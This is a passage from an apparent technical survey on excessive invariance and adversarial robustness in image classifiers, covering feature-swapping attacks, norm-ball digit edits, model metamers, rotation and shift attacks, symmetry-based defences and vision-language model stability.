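Each family of variants is a short list of hand-made edits, with no rule for applying the same edit to every other question or for composing two edits into a third, so the variants need not form a group. An edit can also change the correct answer, so giving the same answer to every variant is not always right. In 8% of the wrong runs, a model missed the detail that had changed and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Such a mistake shows excessive invariance when the edit changes the correct answer but the model's answer stays the same.

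## Inputs built to change the content but not the prediction

Researchers can exploit a trained classifier's excessive invariance by changing what a picture shows while keeping the classifier's output fixed. This has worked on many image classifiers, and training a classifier to resist large norm-bounded perturbations can make it easier. The changes that a network ignores usually don't form the orbits of any group with a simple description, so a list of the network's symmetries leaves out most of them.

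### Swapping the features a classifier ignores

An ordinary network discards information at many layers, which makes it hard to work out what the network ignores. In a 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem with a network that discards nothing until the last step. It maps an image with d values to d outputs and is invertible, so each list of outputs belongs to exactly one image. The first C outputs, z_s, are the scores for the C classes. The classifier ignores the other d − C outputs, called the nuisance variables, z_n.

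To build a test image, they took the scores of image A and the nuisance variables of image B, and ran the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s of A, z_n of B).

The new image has exactly the same scores as A. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), where the first output is the score and the second is the nuisance variable. Image A = (3, 1) has outputs (4, 1), and image B = (2, 3) has outputs (5, 3). Combining A's score with B's nuisance variable gives (4, 3), which is the output for the image (1, 3). This image has A's score but is much closer to B than to A.

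On handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the new images showed the content of B, but all the class probabilities were exactly the same as for A. The invertible network classified ImageNet about as well as an 18-layer ResNet, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. Gradient descent on the pixels produced similar images for an ordinary 152-layer ResNet, which isn't invertible, though the scores matched only approximately.

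Only 1,000 of the 150,528 outputs for an ImageNet photograph are scores, so it isn't surprising that the nuisance variables determine most of an image's appearance. But they can also be used to identify the object. On MNIST, a second classifier that used only the nuisance variables had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own scores.

### Why ordinary training allows this

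Jacobsen and colleagues explain the result with mutual information. I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty about the label y. Since F is invertible, its outputs together contain everything the image reveals about the label:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is what the nuisance variables add once the scores are known. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, rewards only the first term on the right. Once the scores predict the training labels, using further evidence does not lower the loss.

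Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that indicated the correct digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images. When they removed the pixel at test time, the network's error rate was 73.8%, although the digits were intact.

Jacobsen and colleagues propose a loss, independence cross-entropy, that adds a second classifier trained to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and trains the main network to prevent it from doing so. If the nuisance variables contain no information about the label, the scores must contain all of it. They prove that this remains true when the data change, provided that the change does not make the nuisance variables more informative and that knowing the nuisance variables does not make the scores more informative.

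With the new loss, swapping nuisance variables changed a digit's style but not its identity, and the ordinary test error stayed at 0.38%. The new loss also lowered the invertible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% on images missing the pixel that had revealed the digit. When a background texture revealed the digit instead, the new loss lowered the error rate on images with randomised textures from 73.7% to 60.0%.

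But the theorem's main condition did not hold in practice. The second classifier correctly classified 72.3% of MNIST digits from the nuisance variables, compared with about 10% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, those variables still contained at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, so the loss removed at most about half of the information.

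### Digits altered within a norm ball

The swapped images may be any distance from A. The attack is trivial if changes can be any size and only the predicted label has to stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues point out that any 3 a network mistakes for an 8 would then count as a successfully altered 8. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues therefore looked for changes of meaning inside the norm balls used to measure robustness. Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiment in 2020.

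Both papers alter MNIST digits in three steps:

1. Collect training images of other digits, and add copies with small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size.
2. Find a copy that is close to the original digit.
3. Change the original towards that copy. If the budget limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm), keep only the clusters of changes that are needed to form the new digit. If it limits the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), move every pixel towards the copy as far as the budget allows.

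In addition to the ℓ0 attacks, one researcher edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The successful ℓ0 attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

| Alteration | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
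| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The ℓ0 figure may be slightly too high. People kept the original label for 34 of the 100 images and reached no agreement on 18. That leaves 48, the number given in the text of the 2019 paper.

The clearest result comes from a network with a certificate proving that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but most of the hand-edited digits had become different digits, so keeping the original label was a mistake.

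Tramèr and colleagues also report that every robust model they tested agreed with people less often than an undefended ResNet. On the digits that people relabelled after ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, the ResNet agreed with them 33% of the time and an adversarially trained network never did. This comparison is weak because it covers only about 21 images and the networks have different architectures. The undefended network in the 2019 paper also never agreed with people on these digits, and on the ℓ0 digits it agreed 54% of the time, slightly less than the adversarially trained network's 56%.

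A better-controlled experiment used a single architecture and varied only the training budget. Agreement with people fell as the budget rose, even at budgets below 0.1. The added invariance also covered larger perturbations than the added robustness did. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 was only 6% accurate under PGD at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at detecting when perturbations of that size changed the meaning.

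### Why a norm ball that is too large forces an error

Suppose x is an image of a 3, x₂ is an image of a 5, and the distance between them is at most ε. A classifier that is robust at x, meaning that it predicts "3" everywhere within ε of x, mislabels x₂. Any classifier that labels both images correctly is therefore not robust at x, whatever its architecture or training method. For a classifier to be both robust at x and correct, ε must be smaller than the distance from x to the nearest input with a different correct label.

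A smaller budget avoids this error, but it may leave the network sensitive to harmless changes that exceed the budget. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network that is robust to every perturbation of length 19 must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch, while a guarantee for shorter perturbations doesn't cover the noise. A suitable budget also varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

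A better distance than a norm would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the task. Suppose a distance always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. We could then classify every image correctly with only one labelled example per class, by giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Orbit distance improves on a norm, but it accounts only for symmetries that somebody has already identified.

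The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is much smaller than the budgets in the digit experiments. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and perturbations of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Some defences have aimed for robustness even at 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks were robust to large perturbations.

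### Features that are too robust

It may seem odd that a classifier can ignore changes of meaning and still do well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The true class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features matter most:

- x₁ = z/2, and its sign defines the correct label.
- x₂ is either z or −z. It is almost unrelated to the class in the world at large, but in a cleaned-up data set it equals z with probability above 1 − α/2, where α is small.

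If α = 0.02, a classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ is right at least 99% of the time on the data set, apart from a few mislabelled examples. Since x₂ is +1 or −1, no perturbation of 0.99 or less per feature can change the prediction, so a standard robustness test with that limit would also give 99%. But x₁ is only ½ or −½, so changing it by slightly more than ½ reverses the correct label. An attacker who makes this change whenever the classifier is right reduces its true accuracy to zero.

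Tramèr and colleagues give a real example of such a feature. The number of bright pixels probably has little bearing on whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, even under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4.

If people know that the label doesn't depend on x₂, they can randomise x₂ during training so that the network has to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this by applying small rotations and shifts before each adversarial perturbation. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. Enforcing a task symmetry can therefore reduce excessive invariance by making features that violate the symmetry less useful.

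### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues construct the equivalent for a neural network in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until the network's activations at a chosen layer closely match those produced by a natural image. Later layers receive almost the same values for both inputs, so the network makes the same prediction.

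People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard image networks, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper, and their accuracy was near chance at the last layers. Many of these late-layer metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for speech-recognition networks and for networks trained without labels. Metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks to recognise, which suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network and not required by the task.

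When an unrecognisable metamer closely matches a photograph at the chosen layer, that layer and all later ones retain almost nothing that distinguishes the two. The metamer isn't strictly a case of excessive invariance, though, because it is noise with no correct label, and any of the 1,000 labels the classifier could choose would be wrong.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, though still less so than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. This result is compatible with the digit experiments, in which adversarial training increased excessive invariance. A metamer must match a whole layer of activations, while an altered digit only has to keep the same label, so a changed pen stroke can alter a network's features without changing its prediction.

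The recognisability of a network's metamers also isn't a good guide to its adversarial robustness. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, one with less aliasing and one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. They were equally robust, but the version with less aliasing had more recognisable metamers.

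### Paths of constant confidence

A level set is the set of all inputs at which a function has a given value. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, move along a classifier's level sets from a source image to a target image of another class. Let x be the current image, x_t the target and g the gradient of the loss for the source class. Their algorithm removes the part of the step towards the target that would change the loss to first order:

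Δ = x_t − x, Δ_⊥ = Δ − (Δ · g/‖g‖²)g.

The algorithm then moves x by a fraction of Δ_⊥, adds a small correction that keeps the confidence high, and repeats. For example, if x = (0, 0), the target is (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), it moves x in the direction (0, 4).

In one example, a photograph of a goose gradually changed into one of a Scottish terrier while a ResNet-50 kept classifying it as a goose with high confidence. Across about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five target images each, the final image typically differed from its target by about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

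A near-copy of a terrier photograph that a network labels "goose" is an ordinary adversarial example. The new finding is that confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the source image, here the goose, to the near-copy. With standard attacks, confidence typically fell to almost zero partway between the adversarial example and a genuine image of the class the network assigned it. The region that the network labels "goose" therefore extends in straight lines almost to photographs of other things.

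Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes this insensitivity worse, but their evidence for this comes from only one of the two architectures. They measured average confidence over triangles whose corners were a source image and two of the final images. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, it lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59 and left the final images further from their targets. The adversarially trained transformer was also less confident about the source images, which may explain much of its lower average.

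### Why level sets usually aren't orbits

If a function is smooth and its gradient isn't zero, its level sets have one dimension fewer than the input space. For an ImageNet photograph, that is 150,527 dimensions. The orbits of shifts and rotations have at most three, so they make up a tiny part of the input changes that leave a network's output the same.

Some larger groups have orbits that fill whole level sets. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues constructed a classifier for two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, that ignores ten coordinates and uses only the length of the rest. It was almost 100% accurate on test data. Yet moving a typical inner point by about 0.7 along the ignored coordinates takes it to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. Translations along those ten coordinates and rotations of the other 490 generate a group whose orbits are exactly the level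 sets of the classifier's score.

Trained networks are rarely so regular. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The level set f = 1 rises vertically to (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1) and then continues horizontally to the left. A continuous group of matrices moves points along smooth curves exp(tA)x, which can't turn these corners. The level sets of large ReLU networks have a vast number of such corners.

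A symmetry also has to preserve the output for every input. The change that turns a photograph of a goose into one of a terrier at constant confidence depends on the starting photograph, and the algorithm recomputes its direction at each step. There is usually no reason to expect the same change to preserve the output for another photograph.

The invertible maps that preserve f always form a group whose orbits are the level sets of f, because they include every map that swaps two inputs with the same output and fixes all others. But describing this group requires knowing the output at every input, so the description only restates the function. A group description is useful when one rule covers many inputs, as with shifts along the kernel of the first layer.

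### Better perturbation sets and tests

One response to these results is to replace norm balls with sets of changes that people consider harmless. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes learning a model of natural variation from data and training on the worst variations that model can produce. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies predictions under gradual changes of colour, style, texture or background, which the user describes in words. In one example, making a samosa rounder changed the prediction to gyoza. There is no standard ground truth for how such changes should look, so the evaluation depends partly on visual inspection. These sets can also be too large, because a samosa can be made so round that the picture shows a gyoza, and a certificate that the prediction stays "samosa" is then wrong.

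Other researchers use people or several networks to separate reasonable invariances from accidental ones. *MAME* uses human feedback to guide the search for metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matches each metamer to several networks at once, which makes it more recognisable. With robust vision transformers, however, people had trouble recognising some metamers that looked natural. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looks for both kinds of failure without gradients. For 12 output units of a robust ResNet-50, it found very different images that kept a unit's activation and similar images that silenced it. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the metamer method to graphs.

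Tests can also use edits that should change the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, study models that read values from charts. They prove that an edit fails to reveal an error exactly when the two commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Suppose a model reports twice the true value v:

- Recolouring the chart leaves the wrong answer unchanged, so the model passes an invariance test.
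- Tripling the data triples the answer, from 2v to 6v, so the model passes again.
- Adding 10 to the data should raise the answer by 10 but raises it by 20, which reveals the error.

A set of edits fails to detect an error exactly when the error commutes with every edit in the set. Group theorists call the collection of such errors the centraliser of the set. Adding edits can shrink the centraliser but never enlarge it. Group theory is useful here because it describes the edits, which the tester chooses, and not everything the model ignores.

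### Newer vision-language models

Changes that newer models ignore can often be found without optimisation. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe to a three-striped logo or a third leg to a bird. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

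*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, which is excessive invariance. They were more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

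The score is higher than in 2025, but this doesn't measure progress because the two tests use different pictures. The 16 models also didn't include the strongest of late 2026, and the main test had reasoning switched off. Alzahrani and colleagues tested four models with reasoning, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. *Humanity's First Exam* also reports that extra reasoning gave limited help with basic visual perception.

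Some of the missing information was still inside the models, as it was in the nuisance variables of the invertible network. When Alzahrani and colleagues increased the attention that 14 open models gave to the parts being counted, accuracy rose by 3.3 points, though the models received no new information. They picked the best of 12 settings for each model, so this gain is an upper estimate for the settings they tried.

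## Rotations, shifts and flips as attacks and defences

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by turning the image slightly or moving it a few pixels. A network that is exactly invariant to those transformations is immune to such attacks, but rotating or shifting a real photograph also involves resampling and cropping, which the invariance doesn't cover. Robustness to rotations and shifts gives little protection against pixel perturbations. One defence against pixel perturbations flips and inverts images before classifying them, but the tests so far are too weak to show that it works.

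### Searching over three numbers

An attacker who perturbs the pixels of a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values to choose, while one who can only rotate and shift it has three: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. This makes it practical to try a coarse grid of combinations, using only the network's predictions.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Their grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of every image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found that using 7,500 versions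 lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the 775-version grid seems fine enough.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
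| Worst of the 775 on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search over angles and shifts did no better than a single random guess. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, and on MNIST large flat regions too. Gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. The same kind of search reliably finds high losses in pixel space, and they suggest that low peaks are a greater obstacle for rotations and shifts because these have so few parameters. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range, so it might misclassify an image at 8 and 20 degrees but not at 14.

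Some CIFAR-10 images are much more vulnerable to random transformations than others. Accuracy under the worst of ten independent random transformations was 20%, whereas it would have been about 0.61¹⁰, or below 1%, if all images were equally vulnerable.

Rotating an image within a fixed frame cuts off its corners, so the networks might have failed because the images lost information. To check this, the researchers padded the images with black so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on them. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

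### Training against pixels and training against rotations

Training a network to withstand pixel perturbations hardly helps against rotations and shifts. The table gives accuracy under the grid attack for networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained in different ways.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ perturbations | 1.2% | 6.0% | not tested |
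| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, adversarial training made the network far more fragile. Shifts alone reduced its accuracy to 34%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. When an attacker combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy were roughly additive. Training on rotations didn't protect Kamath and colleagues' CNN against pixel perturbations either.

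A further defence is voting, in which the network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the input and returns the most common label. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting raised accuracy under the grid attack to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Gradient masking can't explain the gain because the grid attack uses no gradients.

Yang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises the network for giving different outputs for an image and its transformed version. Accuracy under the grid attack rose from 71.2% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 90.4% to 92.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

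They also prove that, given unlimited data, robustness to transformations needn't reduce ordinary accuracy. The proof assumes that the possible images fall into separate sets, each containing the transformed versions of one image, and that the correct label doesn't depend on the version. A classifier can then give every image in a set the same label without losing accuracy. The argument doesn't work for norm balls, because balls around different images overlap.

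The assumption of separate sets matters for rotations too. If a classifier had to keep its label within 30 degrees of every possible image, including images already rotated, it would have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because six 30-degree steps turn one into the other. The theorem avoids this because it covers only the rotations that occur in the data. On SVHN, where digits naturally appear at various angles, the penalised network was slightly more accurate on unchanged images than an ordinary one (96.1% against 95.5%). On CIFAR-10 it was slightly less accurate (90.4% against 92.1%).

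### What exact invariance guarantees

If a network is invariant under a group that contains every transformation available to the attacker, it gives all the attacker's versions of an image the same label, so its accuracy under attack equals its accuracy on the original images. One of the vision transformers tested in *Alias-Free ViT* has this property for whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around. It uses adaptive sampling, which means that when it shrinks the grid, it chooses which pixels to keep based on the image's content rather than at fixed positions. Its accuracy was 81.3% both on the original images and under the worst of 169 such shifts.

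The guarantee covers only the shifts in the group, which are whole-pixel shifts. When the attacker could also shift by half a pixel, which requires interpolation, the transformer's accuracy fell to 78.2%. The drop is small partly because the attacker has only four distinct options. Every shift on the half-pixel grid combines a whole-pixel shift, which doesn't change the network's output, with an offset of 0 or ½ pixel along each axis. The paper's alias-free transformer kept an accuracy of 81.1%, but it took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary version.

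Invariance to a few rotations gives even less protection against other rotations. Yang and colleagues attacked a G-CNN built for shifts, quarter turns and reflections. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 16.9% under rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The network's group contains no rotation in that range except the identity.

Cropping also breaks the guarantee. When a camera turns slightly, a column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side, so the movement has no inverse and isn't a group action. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated such movements by cutting 224×224 crops from 256×256 ImageNet images. The table shows how many images kept their label under the worst movement.

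| Network | Accuracy | Same label, 1-pixel shift | Same label, 9-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| AFC, invariant to wrap-around shifts | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 89.5% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are large vision models trained on huge image collections, but they were still unreliable under shifts of a single pixel. AFC, an alias-free convolutional network, did better than either. Exact invariance to wrap-around shifts therefore seems to help with realistic shifts, though it doesn't guarantee invariance to them.

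Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the large models' internal representation of about 40% of images. They counted a change as significant if a different image became the most similar of 1,300 others in the same class. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the label changes, because many images in a class may be almost equally similar.

The crop selection in the last row is a simple defence that needs no retraining. It scores every slightly smaller crop of the image with a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the image shifts by a pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. The defence can fail only when the best crop leaves the frame or a better one enters. The rule doesn't need to find the object, and even a random filter works nearly as well.

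### Rotated point clouds

Rotating a point cloud only changes the coordinates of its points, without the interpolation or cropping involved in rotating an image. A network that is exactly invariant to rotations is therefore fully protected against them, but the most widely used point-cloud networks lack this invariance.

*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attacks four such networks using only their outputs. The attack divides the possible rotations into 64 regions, records how often each region has produced an error, and draws new rotations from the regions that seem most likely to produce another. It fooled the networks on 80% to 93% of ModelNet40 objects on the first try and on 96% to 98% within ten tries. The networks had trained on objects turned only about the vertical axis, while the attack could turn them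 upside down, which makes these rates less surprising.

Small rotations are a harder test. The table shows the success rate against one of the networks, PointNet, when the attacker could try 100 rotations. In the last column, the attacker could then also distort the object by gradient descent.

| Limit on each rotation angle | Rotation only | Rotation, then distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 99.4% | 99.9% |
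| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

Zhao and colleagues highlight a success rate of over 95% within an imperceptible range of rotations, but that figure comes from the last column. At 2.8 degrees, the distortion changed lengths by about 15% on average in the most affected direction. Stretching an object takes it off its rotation orbit, so even a network that is perfectly invariant to rotation could be vulnerable to this attack.

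Training on random rotations gave limited protection. When every training object was rotated at random, PointNet's average accuracy fell to 69%. Rotating only 10% to 30% of them kept accuracy near 90%, but the rotation attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Aligning each point cloud with its principal axes first makes a network exactly invariant, and Schuchardt and Günnemann did this for their certificates. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), a benchmark, separates built-in invariance from robustness gained in training and finds that robustness transfers only in some cases.

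### Flipping and inverting as a defence

*Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2022) uses a network's lack of symmetry to defend it. The simplest version flips every image horizontally before classifying it. If an attacker perturbed the image without knowing about the flip, the flip often restores the correct label.

The gradient explains why. Let m be the margin of the correct class over the attacker's class, R the flip and δ the perturbation. After flipping, the margin changes by about

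∇m(Rx) · Rδ.

If the margin were exactly invariant to flips, ∇m(Rx) would equal R∇m(x). Then ∇m(Rx) · Rδ would equal ∇m(x) · δ, so the attack would work just as well on the flipped image and this defence would give no protection. In an ordinary network, ∇m(Rx) and R∇m(x) can point in quite different directions, and the flipped perturbation then acts more like random noise, which does much less damage.

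A second version replaces each pixel value p with 1 − p, as in a photographic negative, and classifies the result with a separate network trained on negatives. The attacker sees only the network trained on normal images.

If a defence only flips the input, an attacker who knows this can cancel the flip by flipping the perturbed image. Lindqvist's defence against informed attackers therefore classifies four versions of the input (original, flipped, inverted, and both) and returns a label that at least two of them receive. These four transformations form a group, so flipping or inverting the image only reorders the four versions, and the combined classifier is invariant to both operations.

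The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Square Attack was run on 1,000 images.

| Attack | No defence | Flip only | Four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 0.0% | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ of 16/255 | 0.0% | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ of 0.05 | about 5% | 47.5% | 49.0% |

These figures are far above those of any adversarially trained network on RobustBench, but the attacks were weak. In every test in the table, the attacker optimised the perturbation for a single version of the image, even when the defence used four. The PGD attacks also aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. Such targeted perturbations usually transfer less well to a different input or network than untargeted ones, which only need to cause some error. Square Attack was untargeted, and it did the most damage to the defence.

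The results from one AutoAttack component also suggest a problem. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, it left the undefended network with 38% accuracy, while PGD left it with 0.03%.

Lindqvist ran one attack designed for the defence, which used PGD to increase the sum of the losses on all four versions. Accuracy was 75.6%, about ten points higher than under the ordinary attack with the same budget. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so the true accuracy can't be above 65%, and the adaptive attack evidently missed perturbations that exist. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of a different defence, lists higher accuracy under attack than without one, a similar anomaly, among that defence's evaluation flaws.

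Lindqvist attributes the attack's failure to conflicting outputs for the four versions, which mislead the optimisation. A rough calculation suggests that an attack should be able to overcome this conflict. Suppose a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can fool each version separately, and the four perturbations, mapped back to the original image, are perpendicular. Their sum has length 2ε and, to first order, fools all four versions at once. Without the defence, PGD with a budget of 1 reduced accuracy to 4.3%, so a budget of 2 should defeat the defence on most images. Lindqvist reports about 71% accuracy at that budget. The calculation ignores curvature, so only a stronger attack could settle whether the defence holds there.

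No independent test of the defence seems to have appeared. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) extends the idea to a method based on decision trees and describes the original defence again, but doesn't test it independently. There is good reason to doubt the defence until someone does, because *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke 13 defences that had passed similar tests by their developers.

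### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images are also sensitive to small shifts and rotations. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left, with wrap-around, changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no".

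They tested five open models with wrap-around shifts of up to 16 pixels. Depending on the model, a given shift changed the answer 4% to 8% of the time, and at least one of the shifts changed it for 11% to 24% of images. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were similar, at 19% and 17% of images. Rotating the image by 30 degrees one way or the other changed these two models' answers for 15% and 16% of images. Some of those changes may be correct, since a rotation can change the right answer to questions such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Both models were well behind the best models by late 2026.

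Average accuracy can hide this instability. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that shifts made 694 of a small model's correct answers wrong but also corrected 618 wrong ones. Larger models in the three families they tested were more accurate but no more stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, the model's internal representation sometimes changed considerably, although shifts changed it only slightly.

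Familiar content may also make models look more invariant than they are. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models on rotated and rescaled images, including sketches and symbols from unfamiliar scripts. Performance fell sharply on images with little recognisable content, and rotation was the hardest transformation. The models also did better when asked whether two images showed the same object than when asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. This suggests they often match two views by recognising the object, which doesn't work for a symbol they have rarely seen.

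## Equivariant networks compared with ordinary ones

Several studies have tested both equivariant and ordinary networks with adversarial attacks. The equivariant networks usually withstood the attacks better, sometimes by a wide margin. But the networks differed in more than their symmetry, and the most impressive results come from attacks too poorly documented to trust. These comparisons therefore don't establish that symmetry itself protects a network against small pixel perturbations.

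### Geometric attacks and pixel attacks

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, made the first direct comparison. They tested three kinds of rotation-equivariant network:

- G-CNNs, which are equivariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections.
- Harmonic Networks, or H-Nets, which build their filters from circular waves and are equivariant to rotations by any angle.
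- Oriented Response Networks, or ORNs, which rotate their filters during convolution.

The equivariant and ordinary networks had the same number of parameters, about 34,000 on MNIST and 2.6 million on CIFAR-10. One attack rotated images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. Another, stAdv, used gradients to find a local distortion that moves pixels short distances. The table shows the average share of attacks that changed a correct prediction. An attacker who could pick the worst rotation and shift for each image would succeed more often.

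| Data and attack | Ordinary | G-CNN | Other equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation and shift | 6.2% | 3.4% | 20.5% (H-Net) |
| MNIST, local distortion | 92.6% | 80.1% | 77.7% (H-Net) |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shift | 88.4% | 70.1% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, local distortion | 83.4% | 83.1% | not tested |
| ImageNet, rotation and shift | 6.8% | not tested | 5.7% (ORN) |

In these results, the symmetry built into a network predicted its robustness poorly. Of the MNIST networks, only the H-Net was built for rotations by small angles, yet rotations alone fooled it 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the ordinary network. The G-CNN was the most robust to rotations and shifts, although the only rotation in its group within the attack's range is the identity.

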